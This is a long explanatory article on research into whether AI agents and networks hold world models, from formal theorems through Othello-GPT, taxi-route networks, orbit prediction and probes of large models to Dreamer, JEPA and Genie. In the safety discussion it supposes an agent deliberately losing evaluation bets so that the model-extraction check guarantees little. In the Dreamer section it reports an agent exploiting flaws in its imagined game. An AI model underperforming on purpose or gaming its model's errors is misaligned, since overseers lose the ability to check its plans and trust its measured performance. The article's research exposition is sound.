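To test their method, Richens and his co-authors generated random environments with 20 states, five actions and at most five possible results per action. They trained ten agents at each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. They then extracted a model from each agent's choices, using a simplified set of bets. The average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.171 for the least experienced agents with bets of up to ten attempts, and 0.031 for the most experienced agents with the longest bets.

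Longer bets barely reduced the error for the inexperienced agents, which still averaged 0.155 at the greatest depths. This makes sense because the method can't extract information that an agent never had. All the agents also failed completely at some goals, which strictly violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked on average.

Each agent in the experiment already had an explicit model, which it built from its experience and used to plan its bets. The extraction algorithm had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that researchers can recover a model from behaviour alone. But only the proof supports the claim that an agent without a built-in model would acquire one.

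### Coin tosses, blindfolds and averages

The original theorem covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation. An agent that randomises could choose its side of each bet by tossing a coin. At k = 7 it would win half of the time, while the best possible agent would win 62% of the time. A coin-tosser always achieves at least half of the best possible chance on such bets, so its failure rate δ is at most 0.5, and an observer learns nothing from its choices. Cifuentes proves that any randomising agent with δ below 0.5 has to favour the better side of lopsided bets, so an observer can again find the point where its preference switches. The guarantee is somewhat weaker, allowing an error of 0.11 instead of 0.07 at P = 0.5, depth 101 and no failures.

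Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that see their environment only partly. Even if every state looks the same to an agent, good performance on the bets requires information about the true transition probabilities. For example, a blindfolded delivery robot that moves at random will find the door sooner or later, and since the goals have no deadline, it can complete its ten pushes this way. Only the first move takes skill, and to choose it well the robot has to know the door's odds. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends on how the goals are phrased. They refer to the true state of the door, so the robot can achieve them without ever finding out that it has. If they referred only to what the robot observes, a blindfolded robot could perform perfectly while knowing nothing about the door. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

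Nayebi avoids the oddity by having agents bet on whether a given sequence of actions will lead to a given kind of observation. Suppose the robot is looking at a closed door that it heard somebody either lock or unlock a minute ago. The door looks the same either way, but the robot should bet that a push will open it only if it heard the door being unlocked. If its memory treats the two cases alike, it will bet badly in at least one of them. So low regret on such bets requires a memory that distinguishes the two cases.

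A single bet of this kind shows only whether the agent acts as if the chance were above or below one half. To estimate the chance itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between winning if the observation occurs and winning a lottery with a known chance. Raising the lottery's chance step by step shows where the agent starts to prefer the lottery. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and a perfect agent, the estimates are typically within 0.05 of the truth. Nayebi suggests researchers could use this method on the most capable current agents in open-ended settings, since it needs no assumptions about how the environment works.

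However, it recovers a set of predictions about observations. If an agent's only observations are text, the theorem guarantees information about what text will come next, but not about anything beyond the text.

Nayebi also drops the requirement that the agent do well at every goal, and requires only a low average failure rate. The regret on a bet is the probability of choosing the worse side multiplied by how much worse that side is. At k = 5 in the table, an agent that picks the worse side one time in ten loses about 8% of its best possible chance. On a nearly even bet, an agent with the same error rate loses almost nothing. An agent with low average regret therefore seldom gets lopsided bets wrong, and these bets are enough to estimate the probabilities.

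This assumption is much more realistic, but the guaranteed accuracy is now also an average over all transitions. The agent may therefore be badly wrong about a few of them, and those could include dangerous ones, such as what happens when it opens a fire door during a fire.

### What if, and what would have been

The recovered model is causal in the sense that matters for planning. Pearl distinguishes questions about *interventions* ("what will happen if I push?") from questions about *counterfactuals* ("I pushed and the door stayed shut; would it have opened if I had pulled?"). Nayebi proves that good performance on the bets determines approximate answers to questions about interventions, provided that the agent's choice of action really is an intervention, meaning that no hidden circumstances cause both the action and the result.

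However good an agent is, its competence doesn't guarantee that it knows counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose pushing a certain door opens it half of the time, and so does pulling. In one building, the latch jams at random in one direction or the other, so exactly one of the two works at any moment. In another building, the door is randomly locked or unlocked, so either both work or neither does. The latch and the lock reset every second. The transition probabilities are identical in both buildings, and an agent needs exactly the same policy, so it could do perfectly on all the bets without knowing which building it is in. But after a failed push, a pull at that moment would certainly have worked in the first building and certainly have failed in the second. (This problem disappears if every action has only one possible result in each state.)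 People use counterfactuals to decide who was to blame for an accident, so an agent that was very good at getting things done could still lack the information to judge what went wrong.

An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) concerns agents that adapt to changes in their environment rather than to new goals. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model. They add that adapting to such changes requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanging environment.

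For example, suppose a kitchen robot burns some toast, and at the next step the kitchen is smoky and the alarm is ringing. The robot can bring about or avoid this state without knowing whether the smoke set off the alarm or the alarm produced the smoke. If somebody then takes the battery out of the alarm, the robot does need to know, because otherwise it can't tell whether burnt toast will still fill the kitchen with smoke. Anyone who uses these theorems to argue that a deployed system understands its surroundings should therefore check which kind of competence the system has shown.

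### Competence in pieces

All of this assumes an agent with a steady failure rate across a wide range of goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no imperfect agent can have such a rate if the goals may be arbitrarily deep. Suppose an agent reaches 90% of the best possible success rate on some goal. We can make a new goal by requiring the agent to achieve the first one 22 times in a row, returning to the start in between. Its relative success rate on the new goal is at most 0.9²², just under 10%. More repetitions push the rate below any level above zero. The proof covers agents that choose their actions from the present state and the goal, without randomising.

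This limits a claim by Richens and his co-authors that, under their bound, the model becomes as accurate as you like for any failure rate below 1 if the goals are deep enough. That is correct if the failure rate stays fixed as the goals get deeper, but an imperfect agent's failure rate will tend to rise. Suppose each additional subgoal multiplies an agent's chance of success by 0.99. Then the bound is tightest at a depth of about 100, and for P = 0.5 it never guarantees an error below about 0.12.

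Lu and colleagues respond by certifying an agent's model one transition at a time. They construct bets whose best odds depend on a single transition probability, and check whether the agent's choices are consistent with a low failure rate on those bets. For a transition that passes, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

for δ below 0.5. In their test at n = 100, this guaranteed an error of at most 0.67 percentage points, against 5.31 for the older bound. The comparison is a little generous, because n counts attempts in the new proof and subgoals in the old one. At equal depth, the older figure would be about 3.7. The second term also doesn't shrink as n grows. At δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5 the new bound can never fall below 0.03, so for very deep goals and a fixed failure rate the older bound is the better one.

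They also tried the method on an agent that had learned from a limited amount of random wandering in a 625-cell maze. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when they placed these at certified transitions. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. Real systems seem more likely to have this kind of patchy knowledge than a model that is equally good everywhere.

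The main drawback is that certification needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, to compare with the agent's choices. Someone testing a warehouse robot in a simulator has these numbers, but someone who wants to know whether an AI system understands a disease better than doctors do would not. A failed certificate also doesn't prove that the agent lacks an accurate model, because it may have one and plan badly with it.

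### Information without planning

Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. A version of Block's machine illustrates the difference. Their 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state. With 50 bets on each, a table of 100,000 entries could list the right first move for every bet. An agent that looked up its first moves in this table, and then walked back to the right state each time, would meet all the proof's conditions. The table would contain enough information to reconstruct the whole transition function, but nothing in it would resemble planning.

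So the theorem shows that a system has a world model in the working sense of sufficient information, but it can't show that the system has anything like Shea's map, whose parts are used because they match the world. A table also couldn't handle new kinds of goals, whereas a system that planned with the same information could.

The proofs also assume that the agent can get from any state of its environment to any other, since otherwise it couldn't keep returning to the door for another push. A real robot that knocks a vase off a shelf can't return to the state in which the vase was whole. The bets can't measure what an agent knows about events that happen only once, which include most of the catastrophes that people fear from AI.

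Richens and his co-authors hope that their method will nevertheless help with safety. People could use a model extracted from a capable agent to check the agent's plans, and the model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable. This would work only if the agent tried to win the bets. An agent that lost them on purpose would have a high failure rate on the goals the method uses, so the bound would guarantee very little.

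They also conclude that if being good at varied, long-term goals requires an accurate model, an agent can't be reliably good at them in any domain whose workings it can't learn. More computing power wouldn't remove that limit where the relevant data don't exist. An agent could still learn as it went along, but only as fast as the world responds.

The direction of the theorems matters most for whether a general AI would be a tool or an agent. They prove that a system that already pursues goals well has a model. They give no reason to think that a system with a model will start to pursue goals, and weather emulators have models without pursuing any. The agents in the proofs don't have goals of their own either. Each takes its goal as an input, so an agent told to open a door would work just as hard to keep it shut if given that goal instead.

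## Experiments on small networks whose world is fully known

The theorems do not show what a network learns when it is trained only to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models are at first. This is hard to check in a large model, because nobody can write down the true state of everything its training text describes. So researchers have trained smaller networks on toy worlds, such as a board game or a street grid. A short program can compute the true state after any sequence of moves, and researchers can compare that state with what they find inside the network.

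### Othello

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) chose it for *Emergent World Representations* because its rules are simpler than those of chess but it still has far too many possible games for a network to memorise.

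The network Othello-GPT learned from 20 million games of Othello, each written as a list of the squares where the players put their discs. Each square's name was an arbitrary token, and the data included no explicit information about the board, such as C4 being next to C5, or about discs changing colour. The players picked legal moves at random, so the network could learn which moves were allowed but not how to win. On new games, its first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

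To test whether the network had simply memorised games, Li and his co-authors trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. The copy's error rate on games it had not been trained on was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only weight the activity values and add them up, got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. The error rate of a non-linear probe, itself a tiny neural network, fell as low as 1.7%. The same kind of probe got about 26% of squares wrong on an untrained network, so the low error rate depended on the network's training and not only on the probe's ability to work out the board for itself.

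To find out whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues paused it mid-game and adjusted its activity until the probe's output showed one disc as the opposite colour. Changing a disc changes which moves are legal. If the edited board had ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing. Over 1,000 positions, the network made an average of 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. In another 1,000 cases, the edit produced a position that no legal game can reach, and the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The second result is especially good evidence against memorisation, because the training data contained no games that led to those positions.

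The linear probe had failed because it was trained on the wrong labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that the network encodes squares as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. A disc that stays black is therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe for "black" has to match a pattern that reverses with every move. With the new labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for colours. The researchers could also edit the network's representation of the board by adding a single vector to the activity at each layer, which was much simpler than the earlier method and worked as well.

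They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. By then most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to find them. But editing the board still changed the network's moves in these late positions, so it seems to use more than one method at once.

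The result holds for more than one network design. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports that linear codes for the board appear even in single-layer networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama and Mistral. With only 2,000 randomly generated games, the models' error rates ranged from 34% to 77%, but with the full set they all fell below 0.1%. Prior training on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello. All of them made more errors when they had to produce two legal moves in a row, with error rates of roughly 3% to 6% even after the full training.

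Yuan and Søgaard criticise probes for picking up accidental correlations, so they compared the models with each other. They looked for a simple mapping from one model's internal activity to another's, and in the best cases the match reached 99%. They take this as evidence against Harnad and against Bender and Koller, who doubted that symbols alone could be enough. The agreement shows that different networks learn much the same thing from the same games, but that could be the same shortcuts rather than the board. The interventions are better evidence that the networks represent the board.

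The latest results add detail without overturning the original claim. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measures the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, a harder test than checking only whether its first choice is legal. The total rises during the game and reaches about 7% at the 58th move. The paper also describes earlier work that found a neuron that responds when a move traps discs and flips those discs in the network's representation of the board. So the network represents the current state of the board, which is a "world model" in the weakest sense, and has at least some of the machinery for updating it.

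### Manhattan taxis

Choosing legal moves can be a very weak test of whether a network has a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four played on a 1,000-row board until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random has no information about the board, but it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

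Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions from one to the other. They trained separate networks on shortest routes, shortest routes under varying traffic, and random walks. The random-walk network had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. Its next turn was almost always legal, and 99% of its routes were legal from start to finish.

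Vafa and colleagues then ran three tougher tests:

- Two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, should leave the same continuations open. The random-walk network passed this *compression* test only about half of the time.
- They tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 of the network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. As a control, they took correct routes and added random errors at the network's own error rate, and the map drawn from those was much closer to the real one.
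- They forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with the legal turn it considered least likely. When they did this to 75% of turns, only 51% of the random-walk network's routes were valid. The shortest-route network was much more fragile, falling from 99% to 66% when they replaced just 1% of turns.

They concluded that their networks were very far from having recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the random-walk network and found a good map (*World Modeling in Transformers*, September 2026).

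They averaged the network's internal activity over many visits to an intersection, then subtracted the average over all intersections. The result is a direction in the space of possible activity that serves as the intersection's code. For 99.6% of intersections, they could use these codes to identify the taxi's location on at least 90% of visits.

The "teleportation" test checks whether the network uses the codes. Suppose the taxi is one block south of its destination, so the correct turn is north. The researchers subtract the code for this intersection and add the code for one a block west of the destination. If the network uses the code, it should now go east. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, and more than half the time for 94.0%. In a sample of 200 cases, the network made the turn that fitted the new location 93% of the time, compared with 8% when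 they added the code of a random intersection.

A map also needs to show which intersections the streets connect. Beckmann and his co-authors inserted the code for an intersection into the network and then gave it a move. For 76.6% of streets, the code that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection. In a separate test, probes that read the network's activity during ordinary rides correctly identified, 89.2% of the time, where each legal move would lead. A record of the present state doesn't include this information about transitions.

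The network also has a code for the direction of the destination, called a goal compass. After it was removed, the network still followed the streets, with more than 99% of its moves legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%.

Beckmann and colleagues argue that the strange routes come from the network losing track of its position on a good map. It happens as follows:

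1. The codes for more than 4,500 intersections are mostly squeezed into 244 dimensions, so they have to overlap. The average angle between a code and its nearest neighbour is 48°. At that angle, a signal of strength 100 for one intersection also registers as a signal of about 67 for the other.
2. After each move, the network combines its record of recent positions with the move and activates the code for the new intersection. On an ordinary ride, this signal is strong enough for the correct intersection to be the most active.
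3. The signal becomes much weaker when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination, and the background noise grows as the ride goes on. Such situations are rare in training, where the typical ride starts nine moves from its destination. In the routes used for the map, the typical distance was 32 moves.
4. If the signal is weak enough, noise can make the wrong intersection the most active. This is usually harmless, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar codes. The next turn is still legal, and the record of recent positions lets the network correct itself.
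5. If the signal weakens further, the wrong intersection may be one with different exits. The network then takes a turn that exists there but not where the taxi is, and anyone drawing a map from its routes has to add an imaginary street.

Most of the illegal moves followed this pattern or a close variant, such as one where several wrong intersections were slightly active at once. The errors were far from random, which may be why the map looked so much worse than the control.

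Beckmann and his co-authors checked their explanation by strengthening the network's code for the correct intersection after every move. The share of test rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success under forced detours rose from 63% to 72%. The compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Even with this help, which relied on knowing the taxi's true position, the network failed more than a quarter of the detour rides. Losing track of the position explains a good part of the network's errors, though probably not all of them.

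The original verdict also still looks right for the other two networks, which Beckmann and colleagues examined in the same way:

| Training routes | Intersections identified on at least 90% of visits | Intersections where teleportation usually worked | Street connections read correctly | Success under forced detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
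| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

All three networks had chosen legal turns almost every time in the original study. Learning the side streets seems to be of little use to a network that only ever takes the best route.

The training objective matters as well. A smaller random-walk network that also learned to predict its own next internal state did best on streets, at 94.8%. Training a network to predict several moves ahead can help too, but in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that it can also strengthen links that are not in the data. They trained a tiny model on two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. When the model also had to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened a link from A to D, because C and D both lead to E.

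### Planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he worked out that orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also acquires something like Newton's law.

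For this they devised the *inductive bias probe*, which, unlike the probes described so far, doesn't look inside the network. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill in gaps one way rather than another when it has few examples. If a network has learned how a world works, it should fill in the gaps according to the true state of that world.

One of their simpler worlds is a row of five squares, with a counter that starts on square 1. The sequence "right" takes it to square 2, and so does "right, right, left", while "right, right" takes it to square 3. Suppose we label each square 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, then fine-tune the network on a few sequences, each paired with the label of the square where it ends. A network that has learned to track the counter should give "right" and "right, right, left" the same label, even if it hasn't trained on either. A network that relies on the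 last move would tend to separate them and group "right" with "right, right".

The researchers repeat the procedure with many sets of labels, because one set proves little. They measure how consistently the network gives the same label to sequences that end in the same state, and how well it separates sequences that end in different states. Both measures are necessary, because a network that gave every sequence the same label would get a perfect score on the first.

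A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, always chose legal moves on the row of five squares. But it scored only 0.48 for treating a square the same way each time and 0.68 for telling squares apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, a transformer that had trained on millions of games did no better on these measures than one that had not.

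Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group together different states that had the same legal next moves. When they fine-tuned one to output the whole Othello board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. The taxi network showed a similar overlap among intersections with the same exits, yet it also contained a detailed map, so such grouping doesn't prove that a network lacks one. The grouping does suggest that a network can use the board to predict the next move without relying on it for a new task.

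For the orbits, they trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² measures how well predictions fit, and 1 is perfect). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predictions were poor. The researchers used software to search for the formula that best fitted them, and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the software to the correct law.

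The comparison somewhat favored that model. A light planet's orbit barely depends on the planet's own mass, m₂, so a list of positions contains little information about m₂, even though the force is proportional to it. But that wouldn't explain why the network's formulas also got the distance wrong.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to design choices. The original network's designers had cut each axis into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and gave the network a separate token for each bin instead of numerical coordinates. At the start of training, the network's codes for neighbouring bins were no more alike than its codes for distant ones, so it had to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. It only partly succeeded. When Liu and his co-authors read the coordinates from the codes it had learned, R² was about 0.86,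 and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Because the network represented distances so poorly, it could hardly have learned a law that depends on them.

Using fewer bins helped, and so did replacing the bins with raw coordinates. But with raw coordinates, small errors built up over successive predictions until planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. Liu and colleagues largely fixed this by adding noise to the positions during training, so the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs.

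Even then, the network didn't learn Newton's version when it received the last 100 positions. A probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activity almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the forces only at about 0.9. When the network received only the last two positions, this reversed, and the probe could read the forces with an R² of about 0.999.

The reason is that two positions are enough for Newton but not for Kepler. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t, and Δt is the time between observations, then approximately

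r(t + Δt) = 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards the sun. The acceleration a(t) comes from gravity, so a network given only two positions has to compute something like the force. Given 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve.

The network with the longer history also made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So training did not push it to learn about forces. Both networks have a model of orbits, and which model is better depends on what happens to the planet next. If a comet knocked the planet off course, the old ellipse would no longer predict its path, but a model based on forces could predict the new path from the planet's new position and velocity.

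So the original failure doesn't prove that transformers can't learn Newtonian forces, but it does show that they can predict very accurately without learning them. The positive result is also limited, because every planet in the new experiment orbited a sun of the same mass, and Liu and his co-authors used only linear probes.

### When behaviour, probes and interventions disagree

The random-walk taxi network contained a good map that its behaviour did not reveal. Chess illustrates the opposite problem, where a probe finds information that the network may never use.

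In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 versions of a chess network and tested them against opponents that made only legal moves. One opponent always chose the move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. None of the networks reliably obeyed the rules. One network, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 97% of its games against that opponent and in 67% against an opponent that moved at random.

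Another opponent chose whichever move made a probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. If the network based its moves on the board that the probe was reading, this should have caused many illegal moves. It caused them in only 54% of games, a smaller share than random play did. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks, the board that a probe finds has no causal role in choosing the next move. But their probes read the last layer, and a network could have used the board in earlier layers and then just carried it through to the last. The successful edits to Othello-GPT began in its middle layers.

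The shortest-route taxi network may be a similar case. In the original study, a probe identified the taxi's current intersection 91% of the time, which looked like good evidence of a map, but teleportation usually worked for only about 15% of intersections.

Interventions are the best of the three methods for finding out what a network uses, but a failed one is hard to interpret. The researcher may have edited the wrong layer, used the wrong code or made the edit too strong. In the random-walk taxi network, the success rate of teleportation ranged from 49% to 93%, depending only on how strongly Beckmann and colleagues added one code and subtracted the other. A successful intervention is more informative, particularly if a random edit of the same size does nothing. But it shows only that the network can use the information in the situations tested. The network may also be using something else,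 as in the late stages of Othello.

A probe can score fairly well even on an untrained network. Beckmann and colleagues predicted the latitude and longitude of intersections from the trained network's codes with an R² of 0.988, but they also got about 0.5 from a network with random settings. They don't claim that the trained network uses those coordinates to navigate. Their evidence that it uses a map comes from teleportation and the compass, and they argue that the map meets conditions for representation similar to Shea's.

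### From toy worlds to general systems

These experiments show that a network can form a model of an unseen world just by learning to predict sequences, and can use that model to make its predictions. This is strong evidence against the claim that such training can only produce surface statistics. It doesn't follow that a large language model has a comparable model of the real world.

Each of these toy worlds follows a few exact rules, and the board and the street map also have a finite number of states. Beckmann and colleagues leave open what else a network would need in a more complicated world. None of the worlds contains another mind, so these experiments can't test for the human kind of world model, which includes other people's beliefs. The training data are also unusually clean, with no lies or jokes in the main set of Othello games. Each network sees millions of examples from one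 small domain, whereas a general system learns about many domains at once, often from only a few mentions.

Researchers also know exactly what to look for in a toy world. Even so, they at first missed the linear representation of the Othello board because they had labelled the discs by colour. Nobody has a list of the right labels for a language model's representation of, say, a hospital.

Training on random data may be another advantage that general systems lack. The taxi network that learned from random walks had by far the best map. The Othello network that learned from random games passed most of Vafa and colleagues' tests, but one that learned from about 140,000 championship games failed as soon as they forced it to depart from its usual moves. People mostly write for a purpose, so ordinary text may be more like championship games than random ones. But the evidence from chess points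 the other way. Against an opponent that moved at random, a network trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in 11% of games, compared with 67% for the network trained on random games. The network trained on human games had more games to learn from, which may explain some of the difference.

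## Tests of large models, and how they compare with people

A language model's training text describes some facts that are easy to check, such as where a city is or what happens when somebody opens a drawer. Researchers have used such facts to extend the toy-world experiments to large models.

### Places, dates and capitals

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark did the best-known early study, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran the Llama-2 language models on tens of thousands of news headlines and names of places, historical figures and artworks, then trained linear probes to predict a location or date from the models' internal activity. With the largest model, the probe predicted the locations of places around the world with an R² of about 0.9, but it did far worse on locations within New York City. The models had trained only on text, so any information the probes found came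 from text.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model uses such information by altering activity inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Activity associated with Dallas set off activity associated with Texas, which together with the word "capital" led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento", and substituting other regions produced their capitals too. If the model had merely memorised "Dallas" and "Austin" as a pair, there would have been no Texas step to replace.

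This is the same kind of evidence as the edited Othello boards, but it covers only one relation between a few places. The researchers estimate that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. So large models contain at least some pieces of a map that they use, but nobody knows how well the pieces fit together.

### Language models as simulators

Another approach is to have a language model simulate the environment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Word to World*, using five text-only worlds. An agent types a command such as "open the drawer", and the model predicts the environment's reply and whether the task is now complete. Three worlds (a household, a set of science experiments and a text adventure) follow fixed rules. The other two, an online shop and a collection of software tools, are more open-ended.

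The researchers tested models from 2025 with three worked examples in the prompt. They also trained two small models on recorded sessions, up to 160,000 for a single world. The table shows the best-known of the prompted models and one trained model, Qwen2.5-7B. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the real reply exactly.

| Text world | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | Consistency over whole tasks |
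|---|---|---|---|
| Household (ALFWorld) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| Science (SciWorld) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| Text adventure (TextWorld) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| Online shop (WebShop) | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| Software tools (StableToolBench) | 0.0% | 48.9% | Single replies only |

For the last column, an agent carried out a task inside the trained model's imagined world, and the researchers then replayed its actions in the real one. They divided the success rate of those replayed actions by the agent's success rate when it worked in the real world from the start. A ratio of 1 means the actions planned in the imagined world succeeded as often as those chosen in the real one.

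In the text adventure, one-step accuracy was a poor guide to whether plans would work. At 70.6% accuracy per step, the model would get five steps in a row right only about 18% of the time if errors were independent, yet plans made in the imagined adventure worked almost as well as plans made in the real one. This is partly because exact matching counts harmless changes of wording as errors. The shop had better one-step accuracy but much worse consistency, mainly because the model had to invent search results for products it couldn't know about. When the researchers gave it real search results to start with, consistency for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

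The trained models did well with new room layouts and even new types of room in the household world, so they had not just memorised floor plans. Most of their training sessions came from GPT-4o, and they did less well with a weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini, which tended to do things GPT-4o would not have done. In the science world, training on sessions from several different agents raised GPT-4o-mini's consistency from 0.49 to 0.81. This resembles the difference between taxi networks trained on shortest routes and those trained on random walks.

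In the household and science worlds, the favourable figures also depend on a full description of the starting state, which the model received but the agent did not. All five worlds are software, so the results don't show whether a language model would predict what happens in a real kitchen equally well.

Agents can benefit from even an imperfect simulator. In the shop, buying a product ends the task, so a mistake is final. Li and his co-authors had agents try the purchase in the imagined shop first, and go ahead only if the model predicted success. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, while GPT-5's rose only from 51% to 53%. With up to 50 checks, GPT-4-turbo's rate was only 26%, apparently because the repeated checks changed how the agent behaved.

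### Learning by imagined experience

Language models acquire whatever world model they have as a by-product of predicting text. Other systems have a separate network whose whole job is to predict an environment. In the Dreamer series, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, an agent practises inside such a network:

1. The agent acts in the real environment, usually a game or a simulated robot, and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward it received.
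2. The world model learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers, and to predict the next list and the reward from the current list and the action.
3. Starting from a stored moment, the agent's policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the result, the policy chooses again, and so on. The third version, DreamerV3, imagines 15 steps at a time, and another network estimates the reward that would come after that.
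4. Training strengthens the actions that led to high imagined reward. The agent then goes back to the real environment with its improved policy and collects more experience.

DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, and in the game Minecraft it learned to mine diamonds without any human examples. Mining a diamond takes many steps in sequence, including making a wooden pickaxe, then a stone one, then an iron one.

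An agent trained this way can also learn to exploit its model's mistakes. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) had an agent practise dodging fireballs in an imagined version of the game Doom. It found a way of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from shooting, but this didn't work in the real game. Making the imagined game more random reduced the problem. A planner searches for the actions its model predicts will score highest, so it tends to find cases where those predictions are too high.

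### Predicting features instead of pixels

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks that trying to predict every detail of the future is a mistake. A camera on a moving car records thousands of leaves, and nobody can predict how each one will flutter. A network trained to predict this motion will use much of its capacity on leaves, and when several futures are possible, it may blur them together.

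His alternative is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part of a video into a list of features. A second encoder does the same for the part that is hidden or still to come. A predictor then predicts the second list from the first, and training measures the error between lists of features, not between images. The encoders can therefore omit the leaves while still representing the cyclist.

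This freedom means the encoders could give every video the same features, in which case the predictor would always be right and the system would have learned nothing. One of several ways to prevent this collapse is to make the second encoder a slowly updated average of the first, so that the two can't easily end up producing the same features for every video.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. To move an object, the system receives a picture of the desired result and turns it into features. It then predicts the features that different sequences of actions would produce, chooses the sequence that comes closest to the goal, carries out the first action and plans again. It performed simple tasks, picking up and placing objects, in laboratories that were not in its training data.

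### Worlds made of video

Google DeepMind's Genie models predict images. Genie 3, from August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can walk around in, generating 24 frames per second in response to the controls. If a user paints a wall, looks away and looks back, the paint is usually still there, even though the designers did not give Genie 3 a 3D model of the scene.

Researchers disagree about whether such systems are simulators or only generate plausible video. Chu and colleagues make the question more precise by listing four abilities a simulator should have: predicting many steps ahead, responding properly to interventions, obeying the constraints of the domain, and being useful to an agent that acts on the predictions. Genie 3 does fairly well at prediction and at responding to interventions, although its scenes stay consistent for only a few minutes and its visual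 memory reaches back about a minute. DeepMind has also made a start on testing its usefulness to agents, by placing one inside Genie's worlds and giving it goals to reach. Genie 3 is weaker at obeying constraints, and DeepMind acknowledged that it can't reproduce real places accurately and has trouble with several characters who affect one another.

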